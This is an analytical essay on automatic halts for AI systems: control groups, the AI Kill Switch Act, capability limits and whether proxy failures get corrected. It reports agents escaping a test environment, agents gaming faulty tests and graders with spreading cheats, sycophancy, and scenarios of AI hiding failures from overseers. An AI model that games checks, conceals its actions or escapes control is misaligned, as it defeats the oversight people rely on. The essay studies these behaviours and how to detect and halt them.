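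Large online services get their control groups from A/B tests, like the Bing experiments described earlier. *Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019) explains how Microsoft uses such comparisons to release software in stages. Without a control group, its engineers could usually detect only changes of about 10% or more, because the readings also varied with the day of the week, holidays and other outside factors. With one, they can often detect changes of less than 1%.

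| Stage | Users | Typical duration | Change the comparison aims to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and staff volunteers | Under 100 to several hundred | Up to 1 week | About 10% |
| Other staff | Hundreds to thousands | Up to 1 week | About 10% |
| Outside volunteers | Tens to hundreds of thousands | 2 to 4 weeks | About 3% in guard measures |
| General public | Hundreds of thousands to millions | 2 to 4 weeks or longer | About 0.5% |

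Microsoft's guard measures include the rate of crashes and freezes, loading time and page views. When one moves past a set threshold, the system alerts the staff responsible. They can also set the system to shut down a release automatically if the effect is "extremely harmful", which means a dramatic fall in key measures. This is a working circuit breaker, and a false trip does little harm because users keep the old version.

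Netflix's guard measures include playback errors, the number of videos that start successfully and how long they take to start. In one test, a bug stopped videos from playing on several devices, and Lindon and colleagues' method detected it in about 11 seconds. In another, the method took about 65 seconds to detect that videos were starting more slowly. The old method would have needed 30 minutes or more. In both cases the system alerted developers, who decided what to do.

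Companies differ in how much of the decision to stop an experiment they leave to people. *Democratizing online controlled experiments at Booking.com* (2017) reports that the travel company could trace a problem to a particular experiment in under a minute and that any employee could stop it. The people running an experiment still weighed its harm against its benefits themselves. *AgentX* (2026) describes a recommendation service where an AI agent judges the live experiments. Severe deterioration blocks a change automatically, while moderate warning signs go to a person for review.

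Running more experiments also produces more false trips. *Online Controlled Experiments at Large Scale* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2013) reports that Bing had more than 200 experiments under way at once. If each harmless experiment had a 5% chance of falsely tripping a single guard measure, about ten in every 200 would stop. That is one reason to reserve automatic shutdown for large effects.

Smaller harms can then get through, especially when a test has too few users to detect them. *Neutral Is Not Free* (2026) proposes blocking a release when its expected loss is too high. Noisy data raise the calculated loss, so a team with a weak test has to collect more evidence before it can release the change. An ordinary test might let the same change through because it found no significant harm.

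The measures that work best for automatic halts are mostly technical, and it is harder to measure whether a change helps people. Xia and colleagues describe a test of a new default view in Microsoft Word for Android phones. Most of the users who sent feedback liked it, but engagement rose among the 30% or so of users who created or edited documents and fell among those who only read them. Switches away from the default view within five seconds of opening a document rose by 13%. People had to work out what the mixed results meant, and the team redesigned the feature.

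### Control groups for AI systems

When an AI developer releases a new model, it can keep a randomly chosen share of users on the old one. If complaints rise only among users of the new model, the developer has evidence against that model and can switch everyone back. If complaints rise in both groups, the cause is probably outside the model.

The control group can be fairly small. With 10,000 people on the old model and 990,000 on the new one, a comparison can detect a difference of about 0.03 standard deviations. But users need to be assigned at random, because those who choose to keep an old model may differ from those who accept a new one.

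A developer with a control group still has to choose what to measure, because comparing two groups on a faulty proxy shows only which group has the higher proxy score. OpenAI compared the sycophantic GPT-4o update with the old model before releasing it, and the new model still seemed to do well.

Expert graders could provide a better measure by reading a random sample of conversations from both groups without knowing which model wrote the answers. A random sample matters because users who are pleased by flattery don't report it. To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, the experts would need to grade 800 conversations, or about 130 hours of work at ten minutes each. Detecting a difference of 0.05 would take 12,800 conversations and more than 2,100 hours, about a year's work for one person.

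Developers can also test each new model on a withheld evaluation, a set of questions and scoring rules kept out of training. The rubric experiments described earlier used a stronger judge this way. A program could halt a release if the new model scores lower than the old one on this evaluation by a set amount. This is faster than waiting for users' outcomes, but the questions may not resemble what users ask.

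The methods differ in cost and speed, so it makes sense to combine them. Automatic guard measures can run all the time, a withheld evaluation can run before every release, and experts can grade a sample each week. Only the first two are fast enough to trigger an immediate halt. The expert grades are more useful for checking whether the automatic measures still track what people want.

### Harms that a comparison can miss

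A control group works only if the change does not affect its members. A heart drug affects only the patient who takes it, but an AI model that fills a website with false reviews can mislead people who have never used it. Suppose the new model causes ten extra harmful incidents per 10,000 of its users and eight extra per 10,000 people in the control group. The measured difference is only two per 10,000, and detecting it takes about 25 times as many people as detecting a difference of ten.

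Developers can sometimes assign whole towns or communities to one version, so that fewer effects cross between groups. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (2026) instead tests a selection method that can abstain when the data don't show that any version is safe. If the harm reaches both groups equally, though, there is no difference to detect.

Some outcomes may appear too slowly to trigger a timely halt. Patients in CAST had been in the trial for ten months on average when the board stopped the drugs, even though the drugs more than doubled the death rate. Xia and colleagues note that measuring whether users return within a week requires a test of about two weeks, and that long-term effects are difficult to estimate at all. If an AI tutor weakens students' ability to work alone, the harm might take a school year to appear, and by then the developer may have replaced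 the model several times.

A breaker can still limit how many people are exposed while the evidence builds. *FIRE* (2026) describes safeguards for experiments connected to live computer systems. Its monitors stopped experiments only after violations became visible, but other safeguards had already restricted which machines the experiments could affect. A developer can similarly limit exposure by releasing a model to a small group and waiting, although this delays any benefits.

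Even a careful trial can lack a comparison group during the period when the harm occurs. In the first part of CAST, every patient took an active drug during the opening phase, so although the investigators thought there were more deaths than expected, they could not tell whether the drugs were responsible. When they continued the trial with moricizine alone, they added a placebo group to the two-week opening phase. The final count for that phase was 17 deaths on moricizine and 3 on placebo, while the main phase showed no apparent difference when the board reviewed it in April 1991. The board stopped the trial that July.

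Unlike deaths in a trial, withheld evaluations can become less reliable when developers use them to choose models. Suppose a team trains 20 equally good versions and releases the one with the highest withheld score. If the scoring errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the winner's score will be about 1.9 standard errors too high on average. If all 20 versions were worse than the current model by that amount, the winner would typically look as good as the current model, and the breaker would not trip.

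Testing the winner again on fresh questions removes this kind of luck, but not a blind spot in the scoring, because versions that exploit the blind spot will keep winning. The monitoring experiments described earlier showed that keeping a judge out of training doesn't fully protect it either. A team that wants a dependable trip signal therefore needs to use one evaluation only for halting releases, replace its questions regularly and have people check a random sample of its grades.

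## What triggers do proposed laws and company commitments use?

AI developers choose which of these measures to build and whether a bad reading stops anything. A law could make those choices for them. In the United States, the most direct attempt is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House on July 23, 2026. Two days before, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

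### What the bill counts as an incident

The bill would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and cut off users. It applies if developing the system used more than $100 million of computing at market prices, the company offers the system to others, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use its shutdown ability after any of four kinds of "covered incident". The table shows how well each kind meets the tests for a legible signal.

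| Covered incident | Direct | Read by rule | Early | Few innocent causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interference with a lawful shutdown order | Yes | Partly | Only after somebody has ordered a shutdown | Not always |
| Unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Yes | The count, but not the cause | No | Yes |
| Concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | No | No | Yes, if somebody notices | No |
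| Pursuit of an unintended goal ("loss of control") | No | Mostly no | Often | No |

The deaths and damage clause looks most like an ordinary breaker because it has a numerical threshold. But it measures harm that has already happened, whereas a reactor must be set to trip well before it reaches the safety limit. The clause also requires somebody to establish that the system caused the losses and that its developer or operator did not intend the conduct, which could take a long investigation.

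A program can check whether a system stopped within a few seconds of a shutdown order. A crash or a lost connection could explain a failure to stop, so someone would still have to interpret the result. The check also can't give the first warning, because somebody must already have seen a reason to order the shutdown. A failed check would be more useful as a signal to move to a stronger method of stopping the system. In *The Law of Stop*, a law article on who may halt AI systems and on what evidence, Perez (2026) points out that a model only produces requests, which ordinary software carries out. An operator can revoke that software's passwords or cut its connection whatever the model writes.

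Concealment would often come before serious harm, but it is harder to detect in systems that are better at it. FindLaw asks how anyone would know if models became very good at hiding their capabilities. The clause also covers concealed intentions, which logs don't record. Even actions can be ambiguous, since an agent that deletes a log file may be hiding something or just freeing up space.

The loss-of-control clause is the broadest. It applies when a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, and it sets no minimum harm. Read literally, it would cover a coding assistant that writes code that recognises the tests instead of solving the problem. Companies would then have to report many minor cases of reward hacking, and officials would have to decide which mattered.

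Some of the clause's examples are much more precise, such as a system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or changing its safety restrictions without permission. A program could check access records for both, and both have few innocent explanations. They are the best signals in the bill for triggering a halt, although an agent can exploit a flawed score without doing either.

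### An official decides

None of these incidents would halt a system automatically. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, determine that an incident has occurred, and then decide whether to order a proportionate response.

The bill's emergency power applies only once an incident has occurred, though some supporters describe a more preventive power. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) quotes one who says the government could act when a system poses "a credible risk of catastrophic harm". Under the bill's instructions for writing the detailed rules, the Secretary must consider requiring companies to be able to slow or restrict a system when there is a credible risk, before an incident occurs.

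A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, but the break-in at Hugging Face was over within days. The Secretary might hear of an incident sooner from another source, but the bill does not require any automatic data feed that would make this likely.

The process would move faster once the Secretary issued an order. The company would have to comply as soon as practicable, even while appealing, and could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day for defying the order. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also go to court.

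The bill does not set conditions for restarting a system. Perez contrasts AI rules with the 2019 grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, when US regulators required specific repairs on each aircraft before it could fly again. Without such conditions, a company might restart a system before anyone has found the fault, as OpenAI did with its tests in July.

There are good reasons to involve an official. Shutting down a widely used AI system could disrupt hospitals or power companies, and the bill tells the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure. Regulators can also act quickly on incomplete evidence. They grounded the 737 MAX within days of its second crash, before they knew the cause.

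But people often fail to act even when they have a clear rule. Perez cites a study in which pilots broke off only about 3% of the landing approaches they should have abandoned because the aircraft was not stable. Perez also describes a chemical leak that killed four workers at a DuPont plant in 2014. Alarms sounded in the control room, but the staff attributed them to a familiar, less dangerous problem.

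### The exclusion for testing

An event counts as a covered incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Without this exclusion, developers would have to report every failure they provoked on purpose, which would cause many false trips.

It may also exclude the event that prompted the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face break-in began inside a structured test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. The sponsors say their bill addresses the problems that incident caused. They could argue that the agents left the test when they escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so this is disputable. A clearer rule would exclude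 only what happens inside the test environment and treat any escape as an incident.

At the end of November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*, lists 12 cosponsors, including two Republicans, and no recorded votes. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the current session ends in January, after which the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. He joins the House Democratic leadership that month, which should improve the bill's chances.

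### Damage spread over many people

Proxy divergence can do a lot of harm without hurting anyone very much. Suppose 50 million people use an AI shopping assistant that its developer rewards for completed purchases. The assistant learns to recommend products that cost slightly more and are no better, and the average user loses 50 cents a month. The total is

50 million × $0.50 = $25 million a month

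so the damage reaches the bill's $100 million threshold after four months. By then the average user has lost two dollars. Few people would notice, and the developer's own figures would show sales going up.

The developer could detect the change by keeping some users on the old version. If monthly spending varies between users with a standard deviation of $100, a difference of 50 cents is 0.005 standard deviations. The sample-size rule used earlier for control groups gives

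n ≈ 16 / 0.005² = 640,000

users in each group. A company with 50 million users could easily manage that, but a regulator has no such groups to compare. The comparison would also show only that people were spending more. Somebody would still have to judge whether they had got anything for the money.

The incident would therefore meet the damage threshold, but people might not know it had. If the assistant had five million users, the incident would take more than three years to meet the threshold. Some harms would never count, because a person flattered into a bad decision may lose neither their life nor any money. Deaths can also be hard to attribute without a control group, as with the heart drugs described earlier.

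The loss-of-control clause may not fill this gap, even though it has no damage threshold. The developer intended the assistant to complete purchases and trained it to do so, so a lawyer could argue that the assistant was pursuing exactly the goal its developer gave it. The clause works better for an agent that departs from its instructions than for one that follows a badly chosen measure.

### Who may halt what

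Perez finds the same weakness across the law. Courts and regulators are fairly good at stopping activities that have already caused large, visible harm. They are much worse at stopping small harms before they add up, partly because a court case depends on somebody coming forward. They also struggle with catastrophes that unfold faster than they can collect evidence.

Perez asks four questions about any power to stop a system: what can technically be stopped, who has the authority to stop it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. For AI agents, different companies may control the model, the software that runs it and the computers it runs on, so each can stop only part of the system. The company that would have to stop also holds most of the evidence, and the agent itself may be able to alter that evidence.

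Perez had two language models from different developers classify about 1,400 reported incidents to see how often harmful AI gets stopped. Nobody stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis. Where a stop would have been possible, people usually lacked the legal authority in cases of economic and informational harm, and more often lacked the technical ability in cases involving physical harm or AI agents. The data include only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, so they probably underrepresent harms like those of the shopping assistant.

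Perez also surveyed 40 laws, policies and other rules for AI and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with a stop button or something similar. It also requires organisations that use such a system to suspend it if they have reason to think it poses certain risks. But it does not settle what evidence is enough or when the system may run again.

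In the United States, no AI-specific law gives officials the power to halt a running system, so they have used other powers. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a demonstrated way to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm.

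The two sides disagreed about what the signal meant, as often happens when a trigger requires judgement. The conditions for restarting were easier to test. Anthropic trained a classifier to block the demonstrated method, and both models were available again by July 1.

Law already supports automatic halts at chemical plants. Regulators require operators to identify and maintain their safety systems, while technical standards specify what those systems must detect and how reliably they must respond. When a measured condition crosses its threshold, the equipment shuts the process down without needing an official's approval. A similar AI law could require automatic halts for a few precisely defined conditions, such as an agent gaining access to its own weights, and let people decide in all other cases.

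### A limit on capability

Some AI developers have proposed a limit that would apply before any harm occurs. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each token, the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next. Researchers calculate

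loss = average of −ln(p)

and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Better predictions lower both numbers.

OpenAI measures this on its own private code, which it keeps out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

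Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on November 30. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which could loosen as safety methods improve. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

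Loss is easy to check against a fixed limit, and developers know it before they release a model. But loss measures capability, and a more capable model may still be safe. A limit on loss could therefore stop a well-behaved model and allow a harmful one. It would not have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Developers measure this loss after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on changes made in later training.

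A capability limit can still serve its purpose of giving developers time to improve their monitoring before they build models that are harder to control. Like a speed limit, it applies to careful developers as well as reckless ones. But it cannot replace an automatic halt that responds to what a system is doing.

### Kaplan's objections

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives examples from Kaplan's comparison of loss with Anthropic's internal capability index.

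| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

Suppose developers had agreed not to let loss fall below 0.89. That limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher on the index. The index comes from Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, and this is a reason for some caution about the exact scores. But GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss and very different scores, which is strong evidence that loss alone is not enough for a trigger.

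Kaplan also argues that developers could change the reading by altering how they organise training or format the test. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders cannot directly compare one company's level with another's. Goodhart's law applies too, because a company could stay within the limit while its models became more capable in ways that loss does not measure.

A company could do this by relying more on reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns in a post that this "may be a more dangerous path", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Models learn reward hacking during reinforcement learning, so a limit meant to make AI safer could lead to more reward hacking.

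Pachocki also proposed using other measurements alongside loss, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. Kaplan favours a combination that includes overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is the most relevant to a circuit breaker, because a breaker relies on its monitor to detect when it should trip.

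### When companies say they will pause

Several leading developers also publish safety frameworks, which describe dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model with those capabilities would need. Like the proposed limit on loss, these frameworks mostly concern what a model could do. Perez found that none of the frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind provides for halting a model that is already running.

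Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. The Next Web reported in November that critics had cited the decision in a public statement calling the company unsafe. A company that pauses alone can fall behind competitors that carry on. Altman and Brockman make this argument for shared rules, and say that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Constantin reports that the pause followed an agent's escape from a training environment. It shows that a company can stop voluntarily after an incident, but it does not commit OpenAI to stopping when a measurement reaches a particular level.

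Stock exchanges deal with a similar problem by halting together at the same thresholds. To do the same, AI developers would need a measure that they could all calculate the same way and outsiders could check. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. It also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data so they can verify the figures.

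Outside evaluators would make it harder for a company to misreport its numbers, but their results may still be unclear. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Much of the evidence Anthropic kept out of the published version had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

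## Does correcting proxies as you go depend on automatic halts?

Proposed laws and company policies mostly leave the decision to halt an AI system with people. That may be good enough if people usually find and repair faulty proxies before the damage gets too large. The argument for correcting proxies as you go runs like this:

1. Every proxy fails somewhere.
2. People notice the failures and repair the proxy.
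3. The harm done during the correction lag stays within bounds.
4. Proxy failure therefore does not add up to a catastrophe.

An automatic halt supports only the premise that harm stays within bounds. It doesn't make proxies more accurate, and people still have to fix them. A halt can alert people to a failure, but only if someone has already chosen a signal for that kind of failure.

Halts help most when the daily harm grows during the lag. Suppose a failure does one unit of harm on its first day. If the daily harm stays the same, a seven-day lag results in seven units of harm. If it doubles each day, the same lag results in 127 units, and a halt after two days would limit the total to three.

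The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor list circuit breakers as one of many controls for limiting harm in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Developers can also make a system's actions reversible or design it to fall back to a safe state when it malfunctions. They can also give it only the access it needs, which doesn't require a trip signal.

The conclusion also holds only if repairs keep up with new failures. If flaws appear at a steady rate, the average number unrepaired at any time is that rate multiplied by the lag between a flaw's appearance and its repair. With twenty new flaws a year and a three-month lag, an average of five are unrepaired. If the lag grows to two years, the average rises to 40, and their combined harm may be large even if each one does little.

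### Why missing signals might not matter

A defender of this approach can accept that most proxy failures give no clear signal, but argue that only fast harm needs an automatic halt and that fast harm tends to be easy to notice. On this view, slow harm leaves time for complaints, audits, lawsuits and new rules.

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, supports the part about slow harm in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), which lists gaps in the argument that superhuman AI would destroy humanity or take control from it. Grace argues that people would have a better chance of controlling a "slow-moving AI power grab" if advanced AI did only a small share of the world's thinking for a long period. Grace also compares AI systems to corporations, which are powerful and pursue goals that differ from most people's, but cause problems that other organised groups can keep under control.

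Grace does not discuss circuit breakers, and she still calls existential risk from AI a reasonable concern. Jenner and Treutlein reply in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (2022) that existing work already answers her objections or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them.

Narayanan and Kapoor support the claim about conspicuous harm. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Organisations also test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades.

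This is persuasive for a robot that steals, because the shop notices, but less so for a shopping assistant that costs each user 50 cents a month, which they may not notice. Slow adoption also gives no protection when a company updates a product people already use, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They do not expect the transition to be smooth by default, and want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

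### Testing the reply on four kinds of failure

The reply sorts failures by speed, but how easy they are to recognize also matters. Harm counts as fast here if most of it would occur before people could act, even if they noticed the problem immediately.

| | Legible | Illegible |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | The 2010 flash crash in US shares | Cheating that spreads between AI agents (experiments) |
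| **Slow** | A hospital tool that failed to predict sepsis | Loss of human influence behind good economic figures (proposed) |

Automatic halts suit failures that give a fast, clear signal. Narayanan and Kapoor cite new trading curbs as an example of successful regulation, but the curbs came only after the flash crash. Knight Capital's losses showed that a clear signal doesn't help unless someone connects it to a halt.

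When a proxy fails slowly and the failure is easy to recognize, people can correct it without an automatic halt. The health software company Epic sold a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the test data contained part of the answer. Hospitals could discover the problem by comparing the tool's alerts with later diagnoses, although patients would be exposed to its errors until somebody made the comparison.

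The reply is weakest in the right-hand column, where neither speed nor slowness makes the failure easy to see.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents that tested whether one agent's cheating makes others cheat. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions prohibited tricks such as writing code that recognises a test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or stop and report the problem.

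In many of the experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model Vaid used most.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the problem, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
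| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The reviewer had rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet a third of the agents that saw the cheats also cheated. Rejecting a cheat did not stop it from spreading, because the rejected code still showed other agents a method that passed the test.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheater in each. Each agent could see six neighbours' code from the previous round, without labels. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The share of all agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, doubling about every two rounds. Monthly audits would be far too slow for agents that complete several rounds in a day.

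The share of code that passes the tests, the most common measure of a programming team's work, would have been misleading. Anyone unaware of the faulty test would have seen more code pass each round, as if the agents were learning.

Better measures were available, though. The AI reviewer recognised nearly every cheat by reading the code. Vaid also used a simple program to flag suspicious code, and after an early revision at least 99% of its flags were correct in the experiments where Vaid reported its precision. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. A breaker could detect this kind of cheating by counting submissions that pass the visible tests but fail the hidden ones. It would then have to do more than reject the code, perhaps by stopping the team or removing the cheat from the shared record, but Vaid has not tested whether removal works.

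Some of the results are also reassuring. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents in the networks kept cheating to 12% instead of 30%. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so those experiments show more about how cheating spreads than about how often it starts.

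Similar cheating began at Google DeepMind without anyone planting it. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, an agent working on mathematical proofs found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem to make it trivially true. The grader accepted the false proofs, and the system automatically added them to a library that other agents used. tbreak, a technology site, reports that the agents had solved 37 problems honestly, then cheated on the remaining 34 in 27 minutes.

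That sudden success could have served as a signal to halt, like Bing's alert for experiments that earn too much. Such a signal would sometimes halt a real breakthrough, but a short pause to check the proofs would do little harm. About a quarter of the agents also objected, by warning others or filing complaints, but they had no way to stop the cheating. A breaker could count such complaints, but agents might not always make them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the swarm that OpenAI's agents formed in July.

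### Good figures and a gradual loss of influence

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a failure that is slow and hard to recognize. Machine learning tries many strategies and keeps those that score well, so it makes goals that people can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, easier to pursue than goals they can't easily measure, such as fewer actual crimes. An automated police system might prevent crime at first but later hide its failures and suppress complaints, while people report feeling safer.

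Christiano expects people to notice and repair such proxies "for a while". As the systems grow more complex, people would need AI to help with the repairs, and they would have to judge that AI by measures that can also fail. People would really get richer for some time, and a country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals. There might never be a "discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails".

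This challenges the premise that people notice failures, and a breaker cannot make them notice. Halts could even make the problem slightly worse. Christiano warns that if people fix small failures promptly, they may never see a medium-sized one that persuades them to undertake a larger reform. A breaker that contained each small failure could have the same effect. The slow decline could then end suddenly, with many automated systems failing together.

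Several commenters on the essay disagreed. Carl Shulman thought a long middle period was unlikely, because people with fairly reliable AI would quickly use it to build better AI and to undo harms such as manipulation by social media. If they had already lost the power to do that, he thought, they would soon lose nearly all control. Rohin Shah expected AI to improve human reasoning enough to solve the measurement problem by default. Tobias Baumann pointed out that organisations already pursue whatever is easy to measure, and that AI might make this better or worse.

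Shulman and Shah's hope is most plausible where people can check the AI's work, as they can with a mathematical proof. Advice about which policy will improve people's lives is harder to check, and an adviser that learns from users' approval may flatter them instead of advising them well.

The economist Robin Hanson objected that Christiano's scenario does not fit what economists know about people who act on others' behalf. *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* quotes Hanson's example of a twelve-year-old monarch who must choose someone to manage the kingdom. Hanson argues that it is far from obvious that the child does worse as the available managers become more capable. This is a fair challenge to any claim that capability alone makes matters worse. But the monarch can eventually inspect the kingdom, whereas Christiano is worried about managers who also control what the monarch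 sees.

Christiano thinks people will probably solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, and does not consider this failure the most likely outcome. He also says that the slow phase might seem to an outsider to last only a year or two. That would leave much less time for ordinary correction than the word "slow" suggests.

### When people stop being necessary

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work. Wages have made up about 60% of US output for over a century. If AI replaced that work, even without malfunctioning or seeking power, companies would depend less on human workers and customers, and governments funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to citizens.

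The usual figures could look excellent throughout. Suppose output grows by 8% a year while labour's share of it falls from 60% to 30% over ten years. Output would then be 2.16 times as large, and total wages would be

0.30 × 2.16 = 0.65

of the original output, compared with 0.60 at the start. Workers would earn 8% more in total even though their share had halved.

Labour's share is a published number, so this decline would not be completely hidden. It is a poor trigger for an automatic halt mainly because it can fall for harmless reasons, and people might still live well on investments or public payments. There would also be no obvious system to halt, since no single one would be responsible for the decline.

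Kulveit and colleagues think people might fail to stop the process even if they saw it. A company that kept people in charge could lose to a competitor that didn't, and companies that had grown rich from AI could use their money to influence politics and public opinion. If so, a better signal would not be enough, because the hard part would be making the repair.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Narayanan and Kapoor take gradual harm to society seriously but think it unlikely to be existential. They use social media as an example of how ordinary correction can struggle. Critics have blamed its recommendation algorithms for many harms, but researchers still disagree about the effects, and regulators have been slow to act. By contrast, it is fairly easy to tell after a crash whether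 the car was at fault. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media.

### Would people act on an alarm?

Even a visible warning may not lead to action. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room while students completed a questionnaire. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. In later versions, students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care.

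Yudkowsky concludes that people who suspect a fire often hesitate because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so they can leave without embarrassment. Yudkowsky argues that no event will do the same for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. People who wait for such an event may therefore act when it is "too late to help much", in the words of Yudkowsky's essay, quoted in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017).

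The record so far supports this. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* notes that people had proposed chess, Go and the Turing test as signs that AGI was near, but there was no general agreement that AGI was near when AI passed each of them.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay replied that people obey fire alarms because schools drill them to, so training might make even a fairly arbitrary threshold work. Another thought that alarms suit frequent, observable dangers but could not work for an unprecedented one.

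Yudkowsky was writing about the arrival of AGI, not faulty proxies, but the same hesitation could delay a repair. An automatic halt avoids that hesitation because people agree on the threshold beforehand and nobody has to be the first to react. No trader had to call for a halt in March 2020, for example. But it is difficult to agree in advance on a measure for a danger people have not seen before.

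### How common each kind of failure would have to be

Defenders of correcting proxies as you go can accept that legible failures are common. They need people to read the available evidence of slow failures and act on it, and they need somebody to have built an automatic halt or limited the system's access before a fast failure happens.

They have more to show about illegible failures. They must show that fast ones are rare or that limits on access keep each one small, and that slow ones nearly always become visible while people can still reverse the damage. A long list of successful repairs is weak evidence for this, because it includes only the failures that somebody noticed.

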